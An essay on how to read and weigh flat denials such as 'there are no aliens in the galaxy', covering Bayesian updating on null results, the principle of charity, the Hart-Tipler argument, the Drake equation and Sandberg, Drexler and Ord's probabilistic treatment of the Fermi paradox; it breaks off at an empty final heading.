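# "There Are No Aliens in the Galaxy": Absolute Claims, Calibrated Probabilities and Charitable Reading

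## Absolute claims, degrees of belief and charitable reading

An absolute claim is one stated without a probability or qualification, such as "there are no aliens in the galaxy", "the species is extinct" or "there is no danger". People often make such claims about matters that nobody has fully checked. Epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and justified belief, offers ways to assess how far the evidence supports such a claim and how sure anyone should be of it. The philosophy of language is also relevant, because a hearer has to work out what the speaker meant before judging whether the claim is true.

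In practice, people mix up the two jobs. Someone who hears "there are no aliens in the galaxy" and replies "you can't know that" may have caught a real overstatement. But if the speaker only meant that aliens are very improbable, the reply doesn't address what they meant. It is easier to start by taking the sentence literally.

### What a denial of existence claims

"There are no aliens in the galaxy" is a universal claim, which is a claim about every member of a domain. Here the domain is everything in the Milky Way, and the claim is that each thing in it is not an alien. In the same way, "there are no Xs here" always means "everything here is a non-X".

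Finding a single alien would refute the claim "there are no aliens in the galaxy." Finding lifeless planets, however many, would not prove it unless someone had searched the whole galaxy with a method that would have detected any alien there. Refuting "there are aliens in the galaxy" would take the same complete search, while a single find would prove it.

How much this matters depends on the size of the domain. "There is no milk in the fridge" is also a universal claim, but a ten-second look settles it. The Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars to check. A speaker can make the claim easier to check by shrinking the domain ("no aliens on the Moon") or by narrowing the word "alien". Bacteria under the ice of a distant moon would refute "there are no aliens" if the word covers microbes, but would not refute "there are no other civilisations".

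A universal claim need not be absolute. For example, "There are probably no aliens in the galaxy" is a claim about every object in the Milky Way, but it is hedged with "probably".

Nobody will search the whole galaxy, so nobody will establish in the strict sense that it contains no aliens. Partial searches can still provide evidence about the claim, but we need degrees of belief to say how much.

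### Credence and the failed search

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, given as a number from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. A credence of 0 means certainty that the claim is false, and a credence of 1 means certainty that it is true. Credences in a claim and its denial add up to 1, so a person who gives 10% to "there are aliens in the galaxy" gives 90% to "there are no aliens in the galaxy".

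Evidence changes credences through conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, gives the example of a player who glimpses a card from a full deck and sees only that it is red. The probability that it is the ace of hearts, given that it is red, is the probability that it is both (1/52) divided by the probability that it is red (1/2), or 1/26.

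Write P(H|O) for the probability of a hypothesis H given an observation O, and ¬H for "H is false". The probability that H and O both hold is P(O|H) × P(H), and it is also P(H|O) × P(O). Setting these equal gives Bayes' rule:

P(H|O) = P(O|H) × P(H) / P(O)

Write the same line for ¬H and divide the first by the second. P(O) cancels, and what remains is the rule in its odds form:

P(H|O) / P(¬H|O) = P(H) / P(¬H) × P(O|H) / P(O|¬H)

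The odds on a claim are the credence in it divided by the credence in its denial, so 50% is odds of 1 to 1 and 75% is odds of 3 to 1. The prior is the credence before considering the evidence, and the posterior is the credence after. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

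Suppose an astronomer thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain planet has a radio transmitter on it. If there is one, her telescope has an 80% chance of picking it up (the detection probability). The telescope never gives a false alarm. She points it at the planet and detects nothing, which is a null result.

If the transmitter is there, the chance of a null result was 20%. If it isn't, the chance was 100%. The likelihood ratio for "there is a transmitter" is therefore 0.2/1, or 1/5, and odds of 1 to 1 become odds of 1 to 5. Her credence falls from 1/2 to 1/6, about 17%. (Counting gives the same answer. Of 100 such planets, 50 have transmitters and the telescope misses 10 of those. The other 50 are silent because they are empty. That makes 60 silent planets, 10 of them with a transmitter.)

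If the search has only a 1% chance of detecting the transmitter, the same null result barely changes her credence. The result has a 99% chance if the transmitter is there and a 100% chance if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 0.99 and her credence falls from 50% to 49.7%.

About 160 null results from searches with a 1% chance of detecting inhabitants would provide as much evidence as one from a search with an 80% chance, and only if the searches are independent. If the inhabitants use lasers and no radio, every radio search will fail for the same reason, so repeating them adds very little evidence.

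The prior also matters, so two astronomers who agree on how strong the search's evidence is can still disagree about the planet. After the 80% search, one who started at 99% would be at about 95%, and one who started at 10% would be at about 2%.

Evidence cannot change a credence of exactly 0, because zero odds stay at zero whatever you multiply them by. Anyone who meant "there are no aliens in the galaxy" with literal 100% certainty would have to stay 100% certain after any report of a signal, however good, and hardly anyone who says the sentence means to commit to that.

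### When absence of evidence counts

The astronomer's credence fell when she found nothing, and this was no accident of the numbers. If finding something would raise a credence, not finding it must lower it. Read the Sequences' *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, an essay from an online collection on reasoning, gives the short proof. Let E be "the search finds a signal". Then:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H|E) + P(¬E) × P(H|¬E)

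P(H) is thus a weighted average of P(H|E) and P(H|¬E), so if P(H|E) is above P(H), P(H|¬E) is below it.

(Both outcomes must have had some chance of happening.) The essay applies this to testimony that Earl Warren, later governor of California, gave at a congressional hearing in February 1942. When a questioner pointed out that Japanese-Americans had committed no sabotage, Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it suggested to him that saboteurs were waiting. But the lack of sabotage was evidence against a plot, because even though hidden saboteurs might wait, people who are not saboteurs are even less likely to commit sabotage. Warren would surely have counted sabotage as evidence for the plot, so he could not also count its absence as evidence for the plot.

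Stephens thinks the common saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is false in most of the cases where people use it. The astronomer Carl Sagan used it against people who argue that, since there is no evidence of intelligent life on other planets, there is none. For a null result to count against a hypothesis, Stephens says, somebody must actually have looked for the evidence, and that evidence must be more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The person judging the hypothesis must also not already be certain of it, and must take all relevant background knowledge into account.

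His example is a cabin in the snow. The absence of bear tracks outside is evidence that no bear has come by. But if a friend staying at the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks, there will be no tracks either way, so their absence is not evidence. Nor is it evidence if nobody has looked outside, because someone who doesn't look sees no tracks whether or not a bear came. The saying is right in such cases. Tuzet (2015) similarly distinguishes merely lacking evidence from having a negative test result. The argument from ignorance is the fallacy of treating a claim as false because there is no evidence for it, or as true because there is none against it, though Tuzet grants that even a plain lack of evidence sometimes has weight.

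The saying is also right as strict logic, because a failure to prove that aliens exist does not entail that they don't. Stephens allows that Sagan may have meant only this. He traces part of the saying's appeal to medical statistics, where a trial with too few patients will often show no difference between a drug and a placebo even when the drug works. What statisticians call the power of a test is its detection probability, the chance that it finds a real effect.

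For searches that were carried out but had little chance of success, the saying is strictly false but close enough to true for most purposes. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence as a limit*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expresses this as a formula. Let p be the probability of finding the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and let r be how many times more probable the find is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio of a null result, in favour of the denial, is (1 − p/r) / (1 − p). If r stays fixed while p shrinks towards zero, the ratio approaches 1, which means no update. So the useful reply to "we have looked and found no aliens" is to ask how likely the search was to find them. Stephens's argument gives the direction of the change but, as he says, not its size.

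People sometimes reject a claim because they lack a good argument for it, rather than because an expected observation is missing, as in "there is no good reason to think there are aliens, so there aren't any". *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against* (Eva and Hartmann, 2017) shows when such reasoning is sound. In its model, a person is unsure how many good arguments for a hypothesis exist. Finding none lowers the person's credence in the hypothesis if three conditions hold: the hypothesis is more probable the more good arguments there are; the person is less likely to have found none the more there are; and, once the number is known, not having found one has no further bearing on the hypothesis.

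Suppose, with invented figures, that a person thinks it equally likely that there is one good argument for aliens or none. They would put the probability of aliens at 80% if the argument exists and 30% if it doesn't, which gives 55% overall. If the argument exists, diligent reading has a 50% chance of finding it. If the person reads diligently and finds nothing, their credence that the argument exists drops from 1/2 to 1/3, and their credence in aliens drops to about 47%.

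The same reasoning also works in reverse. Someone who has found no good argument against aliens can use that fact to raise their credence again, and Eva and Hartmann agree that it is selective to count only the missing arguments on one side. They allow an exception, based on the philosopher N. R. Hanson's view that proving a thing's non-existence normally just means observing that there is no good reason to believe in it. Nobody has a separate disproof of green goblins, for example. If Hanson is right, there are no arguments on the other side to overlook. This exception may hold for goblins, but it does not fit aliens well, because one can argue against them directly, for instance by arguing that life almost never gets started. A lack of good arguments against aliens therefore has to be counted along with a lack of good arguments for them.

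### Calibration

Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and results, is one test of how good a person's credences are. If someone is well calibrated, about 90% of the claims to which they give 90% turn out true, as do about 60% of those to which they give 60%. Calibration is a property of many judgements taken together. If someone gives 90% to "there are no aliens in the galaxy" and an alien turns up next week, that alone doesn't show bad calibration, since about one in ten such claims should be false. Flat claims count too if the speaker meant them as 100%, and then a single false one is enough to make the speaker's calibration imperfect. Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. A person who gives 50% to heads on every toss of a fair coin is well calibrated but hasn't predicted any of the results. This is one reason forecasters also use scoring formulas (explained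 in "Sure and wrong: scoring stated probabilities").

### The principle of charity

Scoring a flat claim as 100% is an interpretation, because the speaker gave no number. The principle of charity is the rule that one should prefer a reasonable reading among those the speaker's words allow. It has a longer and odder history than its everyday use suggests.

The principle of charity got its name from the philosopher Neil L. Wilson, who asked in 1959 how a name gets attached to its bearer. Siantonas (2023), a doctoral thesis on the principle, goes through his example. A man called Charles uses the name "Caesar" in five statements. He says that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, was addicted to the ablative absolute (a Latin construction), and was married to Boudica, the British queen. An investigator who knows no Roman history examines every individual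 in the universe to find out whom Charles means, and finds that one was married to Boudica and that the other four statements are true of another. Wilson's rule is to choose the individual who makes the largest number of Charles's statements true, so "Caesar" refers to Julius Caesar. Charles is still wrong about the marriage, but we can say so only because we have used the principle to settle whom he is talking about.

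In 1960, the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine applied the idea to the harder case of a linguist translating an unknown language without a dictionary or interpreter. If her translations have the speakers readily affirming contradictions, she should suspect the translations. Quine argued that, beyond a certain point, silliness in the speaker is less likely than a mistake by the translator. Siantonas compares this to David Hume's argument about miracles, where one must also choose the less improbable of two possibilities, that the miracle happened or that the testimony for it is false. The same reasoning applies within a single language. When someone answers a question with "yes and no", listeners assume that the question has two senses, not that the person believes a contradiction.

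Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, gave charity a much larger role. An interpreter can't know what a stranger's words mean without knowing what the stranger believes, and vice versa. Davidson therefore started by assuming that speakers are mostly right about their surroundings. If Kurt says "Es regnet" when it is raining near him and not otherwise, the interpreter may take the words to mean that it is raining. Lewiński, in *The Paradox of Charity*, stresses that for Davidson this assumption is a requirement for understanding and has nothing to do with generosity, because people can't understand each other, or even disagree intelligibly, without a large background of agreement. The versions of charity differ enough that Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, defends Wilson's separately from those of Quine and Davidson.

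A reader who puts too much weight on interpreting people's beliefs as true reaches strange conclusions. Davidson doubted that anyone had ever really believed the earth was flat, because someone that wrong about the earth might not be talking about the earth at all. Siantonas replies that Aristotle named and argued against people who believed it, and that the belief was not unreasonable before there was good evidence against it.

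Richard Grandy made a related complaint in 1973, using the example of Paul, who arrives at a party, looks at a man drinking a martini, and says "The man with a martini is a philosopher". The man is not a philosopher, but there is a philosopher drinking a martini in the garden, whom Paul has never seen. An interpreter determined to make Paul's sentence true would have to say that Paul was talking about the man in the garden. Grandy proposed a principle of humanity, under which interpreters attribute to speakers the beliefs and desires they would have themselves in the speakers' place. Anyone in Paul's place might mistake the man in front of them for a philosopher. Davidson's own formulation allows for errors that an interpreter can explain, so it is less vulnerable to this example than a simple rule of maximising truth. Grandy's principle is still more useful for interpreting flat denials,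 because a hearer who applies it has to ask what grounds the speaker had.

The British philosopher Paul Grice observed in 1975 that hearers presume some cooperation from speakers in conversation, and he described it in maxims. The maxim of quality is to try to say what is true, and not to say what one believes to be false or lacks adequate evidence for. The maxim of quantity is to say as much as the purpose of the exchange requires and no more. A hearer of "there are no aliens in the galaxy" may therefore presume that the speaker has some grounds for the claim (quality), and that someone who gave it only 60% would have said "probably", at least where the difference mattered (quantity). This suggests that the speaker is highly confident. It doesn't settle whether flat assertion requires certainty, a question that "There's probably no God" raises more sharply.

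In debates and textbooks, the principle of charity is a more modest rule for handling other people's arguments. As Lewiński recounts, the philosopher Michael Scriven told critics in 1976 to look for the best interpretation of a text rather than the worst, partly out of fairness and partly because an author can easily patch an argument that a critic has beaten on a technicality. Others thought Scriven allowed critics to rewrite too much. Ralph Johnson responded, "Benefit of the doubt, si; whitewash, no!" Trudy Govier, who favoured a moderate version, distinguished understanding from agreement, writing that "We do not have to agree to understand."

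A charitable hearer might take the speaker to mean "I am at least 95% sure that ours is the only civilisation in the galaxy". That is far more sensible than a literal 100%, but it may still be much too confident. If all the speaker has is a prior of 50% and a null result from a search with a 1% detection probability, the evidence supports about 50% confidence, so the claim is unjustified even on the charitable reading.

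An interpreter may go further and read the speaker as saying something the interpreter already agrees with, such as "aliens are probably rare". In *Avoiding Toxic Charity in Argumentation*, Stevens calls this egocentric charity, which means looking for the reading that seems strongest from the interpreter's own point of view. It can leave speakers with an argument they would not recognise as theirs. She contrasts it with emic charity, where the interpreter looks for what made the argument seem strong to the person who gave it. She thinks emic charity isn't enough on its own either, because a hearer can understand someone's reasons without treating them as reasons that might be good. She advises doing both, for instance by starting from the speaker's point of view and then asking what in it could count as a reason for oneself.

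Lewiński's paradox is that an onlooker who is charitable to one side of a dispute easily becomes uncharitable to the other. Suppose one person says "there are no aliens in the galaxy" and another answers "you can't know that". If the onlooker softens the claim to "there are very probably none", the objector seems to have attacked something nobody said. But the speaker did say it flatly, and the objector may have been the only one who paid attention to the wording.

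## "There are no aliens in the galaxy": turning a denial into a probability

Before putting a probability on "there are no aliens in the galaxy", a person has to decide what the sentence means. They have to choose what counts as an alien, how much of the galaxy to include, and whether "there are" means now or at any point in the galaxy's history.

Some of the resulting claims imply others, and a claim can't be more probable than one it implies. If the galaxy has no life beyond Earth, it has no other civilisations either, so "no alien life" is at most as probable as "no alien civilisations". Likewise, "none ever" is at most as probable as "none now", and "none in the galaxy" is at most as probable as "none nearby". These probabilities can differ enormously. Suppose a hundred alien civilisations were scattered at random among the galaxy's roughly 300 billion stars. Only about 2,500 of those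 stars lie within 60 light-years of us, so the chance that any of the hundred is that close is about one in a million. "There are no aliens within 60 light-years" would then almost certainly be true, even though "there are no aliens in the galaxy" would be false.

Most of the scientific dispute is about civilisations, and on that reading a galaxy full of microbes counts as empty.

### Hart, Tipler and the reply of Sagan and Newman

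The physicist Enrico Fermi is supposed to have asked over lunch in 1950 where everybody was. The argument people now attach to his question comes from *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (Hart, 1975). Hart starts from an observation he labels Fact A, that no intelligent beings from space are on Earth now. He argues that if other civilisations existed, they would eventually have developed space travel and settled the galaxy, as humans settled the Earth. He concludes that "they are not here; therefore they do not exist."

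This argument works only if every other explanation of Fact A fails. Hart rejects the explanation that interstellar travel is too hard. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would reach Sirius in 88 years, which the crew could spend frozen or raising the generation that will arrive. If nuclear-powered, it would have to set out with about nine times its own weight in fuel, which he considers modest. He also doubts that aliens simply haven't had time to get here. If colonies kept sending out ships at that speed, they would cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years, or about twice that if they paused between voyages. Any aliens still on their way would therefore have to have started within the last two million years or so, just before us. Hart thinks that would be a remarkable coincidence in a galaxy some ten billion years old.

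Aliens may also prefer contemplation, destroy themselves, or keep the Earth as a nature reserve. Hart replies that any such explanation has to hold for every civilisation at every stage of its history, because one exception would be enough to fill the galaxy. The strength of this reply depends on how many civilisations there are. If each has a 99% chance of never spreading, and they decide independently, the chance that 10,000 of them all stay at home is about 2 × 10^-44. For ten civilisations it is 90%. Fact A is therefore strong evidence against a galaxy with many civilisations, but hardly any evidence against one with few. This conclusion depends on the assumption of independence. If settling other stars is impossible for some reason that nobody on Earth has discovered, all 10,000 will stay at home.

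Hart introduces his best-known sentence as the "rather loose form" of an argument that he thinks basically correct. Later in the paper he calls it "very likely" that we are the only intelligent beings in the galaxy, and he allows that our descendants might meet a few civilisations that never took to travelling, though the number "could well be zero". The rest of his paper therefore supports the charitable reading that he meant a high probability.

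The physicist Frank Tipler titled his 1980 paper *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist*. According to the summary in Ornstein's *Extraterrestrial intelligence* (1982), Tipler replaced Hart's settlers with von Neumann machines, which build copies of themselves from whatever they find. He argued that machines are cheaper to send and less fragile than living crews, and that if aliens existed, the galaxy would by now be so full of their machines that we could not have missed them. Senator William Proxmire cited Tipler in 1981 when he ended funding for NASA's search.

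In 1981 the astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleague William Newman modelled settlement as a slow diffusion, in which colonies send out ships only as their populations grow, and concluded that it could take far longer than Hart supposed. In 1983 they argued that machines which copy themselves without limit would endanger their makers along with everyone else, so a prudent civilisation would not build them and would try to stop others from doing so.

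*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) cites estimates of the time needed to settle the galaxy that run from under a million years to ten billion, with most near ten million. If settlement takes ten billion years, Hart's coincidence disappears. If it takes ten million, Sagan and Newman need the prudence argument, and Hart's point about exceptions applies to it, because every civilisation would have to be prudent or be policed by one that was. Robert Freitas, in *There Is No Fermi Paradox* (1985), dismisses the Hart-Tipler argument as a "sophism", which seems too harsh. The argument does lower the probability of a galaxy with thousands of old civilisations, but it doesn't show that there are none.

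In *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, a petition in the journal *Science*, Sagan (1982) and 68 other signatories backed a radio search that would be over a million times more thorough than all earlier ones together. They wrote that the results would have profound implications "whether positive or negative", which makes sense only if a null result from a good enough search would be evidence against aliens. So Sagan's fondness for "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" doesn't mean he thought silence could never count against them.

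### "Yes, there have been aliens"

People have made equally bold claims that aliens exist or once existed. The summary above Sagan and Drake's 1970s article *The Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* said there could be "little doubt" that more advanced civilisations exist elsewhere in the universe. A 2016 *New York Times* article headlined "Yes, There Have Been Aliens" concluded that alien civilisations "almost certainly existed at some point in cosmic history".

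The article argued from the number of planets in habitable zones (at distances from their stars that allow liquid water). The universe has so many of these planets that we are the first civilisation only if the chance of one evolving on such a planet is below one in 10 billion trillion, or 10^-22. The article said that believing in a chance that small "borders on the irrational".

The physicist Ted Bunn replied on his blog the same day, in *We still don’t know if there have been alien civilizations*, that this assumes what it sets out to prove. Nobody has any evidence about the chance in question. As long as it isn't zero, anyone who wonders about it will be living on a planet where a civilisation evolved, so in Bunn's view our own case fits every nonzero value equally well. A reader who rejects 10^-22 because it looks absurdly small is reporting a prior. Bunn objects to calling other people's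 priors irrational, not to priors themselves.

Even if the article were right, it would not refute "there are no aliens in the galaxy", because it was about the whole universe over all of its history. If the Milky Way has, say, 20 billion suitable planets, the matching threshold for our galaxy is one in 20 billion. A chance per planet between that and 10^-22 would probably leave the universe with many civilisations and our galaxy with only one.

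### The Drake equation

To estimate the number of civilisations, astronomers usually start from a formula that Frank Drake introduced in 1961:

N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

N is the expected number of civilisations in the Milky Way that we could detect now. R* is the number of stars that form each year, fp the fraction of stars with planets, and ne the number of habitable planets in each such system. Then fl is the fraction of those planets on which life starts, fi the fraction of planets with life that produce intelligence, and fc the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable. L is the number of years they stay detectable.

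The factors before L give the number of new detectable civilisations per year, and multiplying by L gives the number that exist at one time. Similarly, a shop where ten customers arrive every hour and each stays for half an hour has, on average, five customers in it. With invented values of ten new stars a year, half of them with planets, and an average of 0.2 habitable planets in each of those systems, the galaxy gains one habitable planet a year. If one in ten passes each of the next three stages, the galaxy gains one detectable civilisation every thousand years, and if civilisations last 10,000 years, N is 10. Lowering only the chance that life starts, from one in ten to one in a billion, reduces N to one ten-millionth.

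N is an expected number, so an N of 1 means an average of one civilisation, not exactly one. The chance of an empty galaxy is very nearly e^-N, which is about 37% when N is 1.

Astronomers can now measure the early factors in the Drake equation fairly well. They can't measure the chance that life starts, so they guess, and the result depends on that guess. Scientific American's *How Many Aliens Are in the Milky Way?* gives an example from 2020, when Tom Westby and Christopher Conselice calculated that the galaxy should contain at least 36 communicating civilisations. They assumed that other Earth-like planets develop intelligent life at about the same age as Earth did. The astronomer David Kipping said he saw no evidence that this assumption was safe.

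### Why a best guess misleads

Sandberg and colleagues argue that the trouble comes from using a single number for each factor. In a blog post also called *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg writes that anyone who enters 0.1 for a factor is claiming to know that it is 0.1, and should give either a range or an argument for that exact value.

Their toy example multiplies nine factors to get the chance of a civilisation at any one star. If each factor is 0.1, that chance is one in a billion, and the expected number of civilisations among 100 billion stars is 100. The chance that no star has a civilisation is then about e^-100, or 3.7 × 10^-44, so anyone who accepted these estimates would find an empty galaxy very hard to explain.

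Now suppose we know only that each factor lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. The average of each factor is still 0.1, and the expected number of civilisations is still 100. But when Sandberg and colleagues drew the nine factors at random many times, the galaxy contained no civilisations in 21% of cases.

A simpler case shows how this can happen. Suppose a galaxy is equally likely to have 200 civilisations or none. The expected number is 100, yet the chance of an empty galaxy is 50%. In the toy model, a minority of draws with very many civilisations similarly raises the average. The median, which half the draws fall below, is only about 9. If several of the nine factors are small in the same draw, their product is tiny.

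Sandberg and colleagues then applied this to the real equation in two ways. For the first, they took the dozens of published estimates of N, which range from 0.0003 to 100 million, and split them into their factors. They then repeatedly picked a published value for each factor at random and multiplied the values together. The median N was 100, but N was below 1 in 30% of cases. They treat an N below 1 as meaning that we are alone, since the exact calculation differs by only about one percentage point. So even the published guesses, most of them optimistic, imply roughly a one in three chance that we are alone in the galaxy once we account for how much they disagree.

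In the full model they chose the ranges themselves, letting the rate of star formation vary from 1 to 100 a year, the chance of intelligence from 0.001 to 1, and the lifetime of a detectable civilisation from 100 years to 10 billion. They counted each tenfold step within a range as equally likely. They gave the origin of life a far wider range. They describe it as a chemical event that happens at a certain rate in a volume of suitable material over a period of time. The period is uncertain by about three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and the volume by twenty or more. For the rate, they point to a model of protein folding in which a molecule tries shapes at random and the waiting times exceed the age of the universe by a factor of more than 10^200. They settled on a bell curve over orders of magnitude, centred on one origin of life per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of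 fifty orders of magnitude.

The mean of N was 27 million and the median was 0.32. In 52% of cases N was below 1, and in 38% it was so low that we would be alone in the observable universe. The same calculation could therefore be used to support optimism or pessimism, depending on whether someone quotes the mean or the median.

### What the silence adds

These figures are priors. Sandberg and colleagues updated them by Bayes' rule on several null results, one at a time:

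| Evidence | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| 1,000 stars sampled at random, no civilisation at any | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within about 59 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide energy use in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

Hearing nothing from a thousand of the galaxy's 300 billion stars changes the probability that there are no aliens by one percentage point, because it rules out only a galaxy with hundreds of millions of civilisations. The lack of settlement, which is Hart's Fact A, changes it by nearly fifty points.

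For the search of nearby space, the paper gives the probability of no detection as 1 − e^-m, where m is the expected number of civilisations within range. That is the probability that at least one civilisation is within range, and so of a detection. The probability of no detection is e^-m. If there are no civilisations anywhere, m is 0, and the printed formula gives the probability of finding nothing as 0 when it should be 1. If m is 0.1, a search that never misses will find nothing about 90% of the time. The published 57% moves in the right direction, so the error is presumably only in the printed formula.

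The printed settlement formula never puts the chance of an unsettled Earth below two-thirds, however many civilisations there are. Finding Earth unsettled could therefore raise the odds on an empty galaxy by half at most, which would take the probability from 52% to about 62%. The 99.6% must come from a stronger version of the update, in which other civilisations, if they existed, would almost certainly have reached us by now.

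A search can also fail. Sandberg and colleagues allow for systematic failures, which spoil every observation, so repeating the search doesn't help. Wild (2026) reports a possible example in *Something is interfering with alien radio signals in space, new paper claims*, in which plasma around the aliens' home star alters their signals before the signals leave the system. Hart's nature reserve would be another example.

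Suppose there is a 10% chance that a systematic failure in our search would make a settled galaxy look empty. Imagine 100 galaxies that match the prior, so that 52 have no other civilisation and 48 have at least one. All 52 look empty, and so do about 5 of the 48 because of the systematic failure. The rest almost never look empty. About 57 galaxies therefore look empty, and 52 of those have no other civilisation, so the probability that we are alone is 91%. It was 99.6% when we assumed the search could not fail this way, and it falls to 68% if the chance of systematic failure is 50%.

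Sandberg and colleagues describe the corrected answer as a blend of the prior and the infallible posterior. The weight on the prior should be the chance of systematic failure given that the search found nothing. Seeing nothing is itself a reason to suspect that the search failed, so in this example that chance rises from 10% to about 18%, and the blend gives 91%. A reader might use the original 10% instead and get 95%, which is slightly too high.

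### The prior on the origin of life

The 52% depends heavily on the very wide range for the origin of life. Because that range spans fifty orders of magnitude, very few of the simulated galaxies fall near the middle. In most of them, life starts either almost everywhere or almost nowhere, with roughly equal odds, and this split accounts for most of the 52%.

Sandberg and colleagues defend the choice by showing that the result depends little on the details. Raising the typical rate by ten orders of magnitude has only a minor effect, and setting every other factor to its most optimistic published value still gives 41%. But both checks keep the spread of fifty orders of magnitude. By a rough calculation, cutting that spread to five orders and leaving the rest of the model unchanged would lower the 52% to about 30%.

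One can also doubt the reason for the distribution's width. Real proteins fold quickly, and the waiting times beyond 10^200 ages of the universe come from assuming a random search without help. Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that the help came from evolution, which had not started before life began. Something else would have had to provide it then, and proposals for what that was are speculative. This is a fair reason not to rule out extremely low rates, but it is much less clear that it justifies giving them nearly half of the probability.

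The main evidence on the other side is that life on Earth seems to have begun early. According to Scientific American, Kipping's analysis starts from a prior designed to assume as little as possible and treats the time that intelligence takes to evolve as a further unknown. It finds odds of at least 9 to 1 for "life is common" over "life is rare", though Kipping says he wouldn't bet the house on it. The astrophysicist Ed Turner, who had published an earlier analysis of the same question with David Spiegel, praises the work but denies that it makes life nine times more likely to be common than rare. He says that evidence from a single planet can't rule out a very low chance of life beginning.

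If 9 to 1 measures how much better an early start fits common life than rare life, it is a likelihood ratio, and the conclusion to draw from it depends on the prior. Applied to the model of Sandberg and colleagues, it would cut the 52% to somewhere around 18%. But anyone who also accepted their strongest evidence, the settlement update, at full strength would end up back at about 98%. So the width of the prior matters most to people who doubt that aliens would have settled the galaxy.

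The physicist Max Tegmark uses an even wider prior, which treats every order of magnitude of the distance between civilisations as equally likely. Only about six orders of magnitude lie between the size of our galaxy and the size of the observable universe, and infinitely many lie beyond. So once Tegmark accepts that the galaxy is otherwise empty, it follows almost automatically that the observable universe is too. Sandberg and colleagues say their prior is better because it reflects scientific uncertainty about the actual steps involved, and they seem right about this.

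### What the experts think

In *Surveys of the scientific community on the existence of extraterrestrial life* (2025), Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues asked astrobiologists whether they agreed with three statements. Of the 521 who answered the first, 86.6% agreed that at least basic life is likely to exist elsewhere in the universe, and fewer than 2% disagreed. Agreement fell to 67.4% for organisms much larger and more complex than bacteria, and to 58.2% for beings at least as intelligent as humans. Among scientists in other fields, 88.4% agreed with the first statement, which gives little support to the idea that people enter astrobiology because they already believe in aliens.

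The 58.2% figure is the share of astrobiologists who agreed that intelligent aliens are likely, not the probability that they exist. If every astrobiologist gave intelligent life a 60% chance, all of them could agree that it is likely, and the result would be 100%. The share who agree can also be much lower than the average probability. In a later survey by the same group, Vickers, Cowie and colleagues' *Surveys of the scientific community on possible detection of extraterrestrial life*, only 6.6% of astrobiologists agreed that scientists had probably found life on the planet K2-18b. The average credence was 28.4% when the researchers counted "strongly disagree" as 5%, "disagree" as 25%, "neutral" as 50%, "agree" as 75% and "strongly agree" as 95%.

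Space Daily's *Two surveys produced a striking divide* (2026) reports that, on the question about intelligent life, 23.6% strongly agreed, 34.6% agreed, 31.6% were neutral and 10.2% disagreed to some degree. The same conversion gives an average credence of about 65%. This is rough, because a neutral vote may mean "fifty-fifty" or "I would rather not speculate". The average also measures only what experts believe. Vickers and colleagues think the consensus on basic life justifies moderate but not high confidence, because the evidence behind it is weak.

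The statements were also about the whole universe, so an astrobiologist can agree with all three and say without contradiction that there are no aliens in the galaxy.

Many people outside the field are more certain. Space Daily also describes an online survey of 6,114 volunteers, in which 62.6% answered that intelligent aliens "definitely" exist, even though they could have chosen "probably", as another 32.4% did. The volunteers came through social media links and were unusually interested in science, so they don't represent the public.

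### How much of the sky have we checked?

A radio telescope aimed at one star also observes the stars behind it. *Simulating the Stellar Bycatch* (Mason, Garrett and Siemion, 2025) used a model of the galaxy to estimate how many of these extra stars an earlier survey had observed. The count from a catalogue of observed stars was 288,315. The model, which includes stars too faint or distant for the catalogue, gave 6,182,364.

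Mason and colleagues conclude from the null result that at most about one in 100,000 star systems within some 8,000 light-years has a transmitter the survey could detect. (The section "All swans are white" explains where such upper limits come from.) To be detectable, a transmitter has to be on almost all the time, send a narrow signal that hardly drifts in frequency, and be about 5,000 times as powerful as the planetary radar of the former Arecibo telescope.

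A limit of one in 100,000 would still leave room for three million transmitters in a galaxy of 300 billion stars. The recount increases the number of stars checked twentyfold, but it raises the probability that we are alone by much less. In the random-sampling formula of Sandberg and colleagues, that probability rises from 52% to about 59% after checking 288,315 stars, and to about 65% after checking 6.2 million, even if we unrealistically assume that the survey would have noticed any civilisation at any of them.

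*Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence* (2026) proposes searching 200,000 old, Sun-like stars within about 650 light-years, and finds that they hardly overlap with the 288,315 stars in the earlier count. Mason and colleagues see the variety of the earlier stars, which were included by chance, as an advantage because it makes the search depend less on assuming that aliens must live around stars like ours. Which stars are better to search depends on where civilisations arise, which nobody knows.

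Other recent searches have looked for different kinds of signal. *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (Croft, 2026) looked for transmissions spread over a wide band of frequencies, which most searches ignore. Flares on a star can look like such a transmission, so Croft counted detections of any strength as possible transmitters for only 32,985 of the stars. Among those, the test for steady signals produced one detection, compared with 1.3 expected by chance alone. Mason has also searched four archived observations at much higher frequencies than usual and again found no candidate. The Royal Astronomical Society's *NAM 2026* (2026) reports her warning that this doesn't mean intelligent life does not exist. The search was so small that it should barely change anyone's credence.

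### A probability from October 2026

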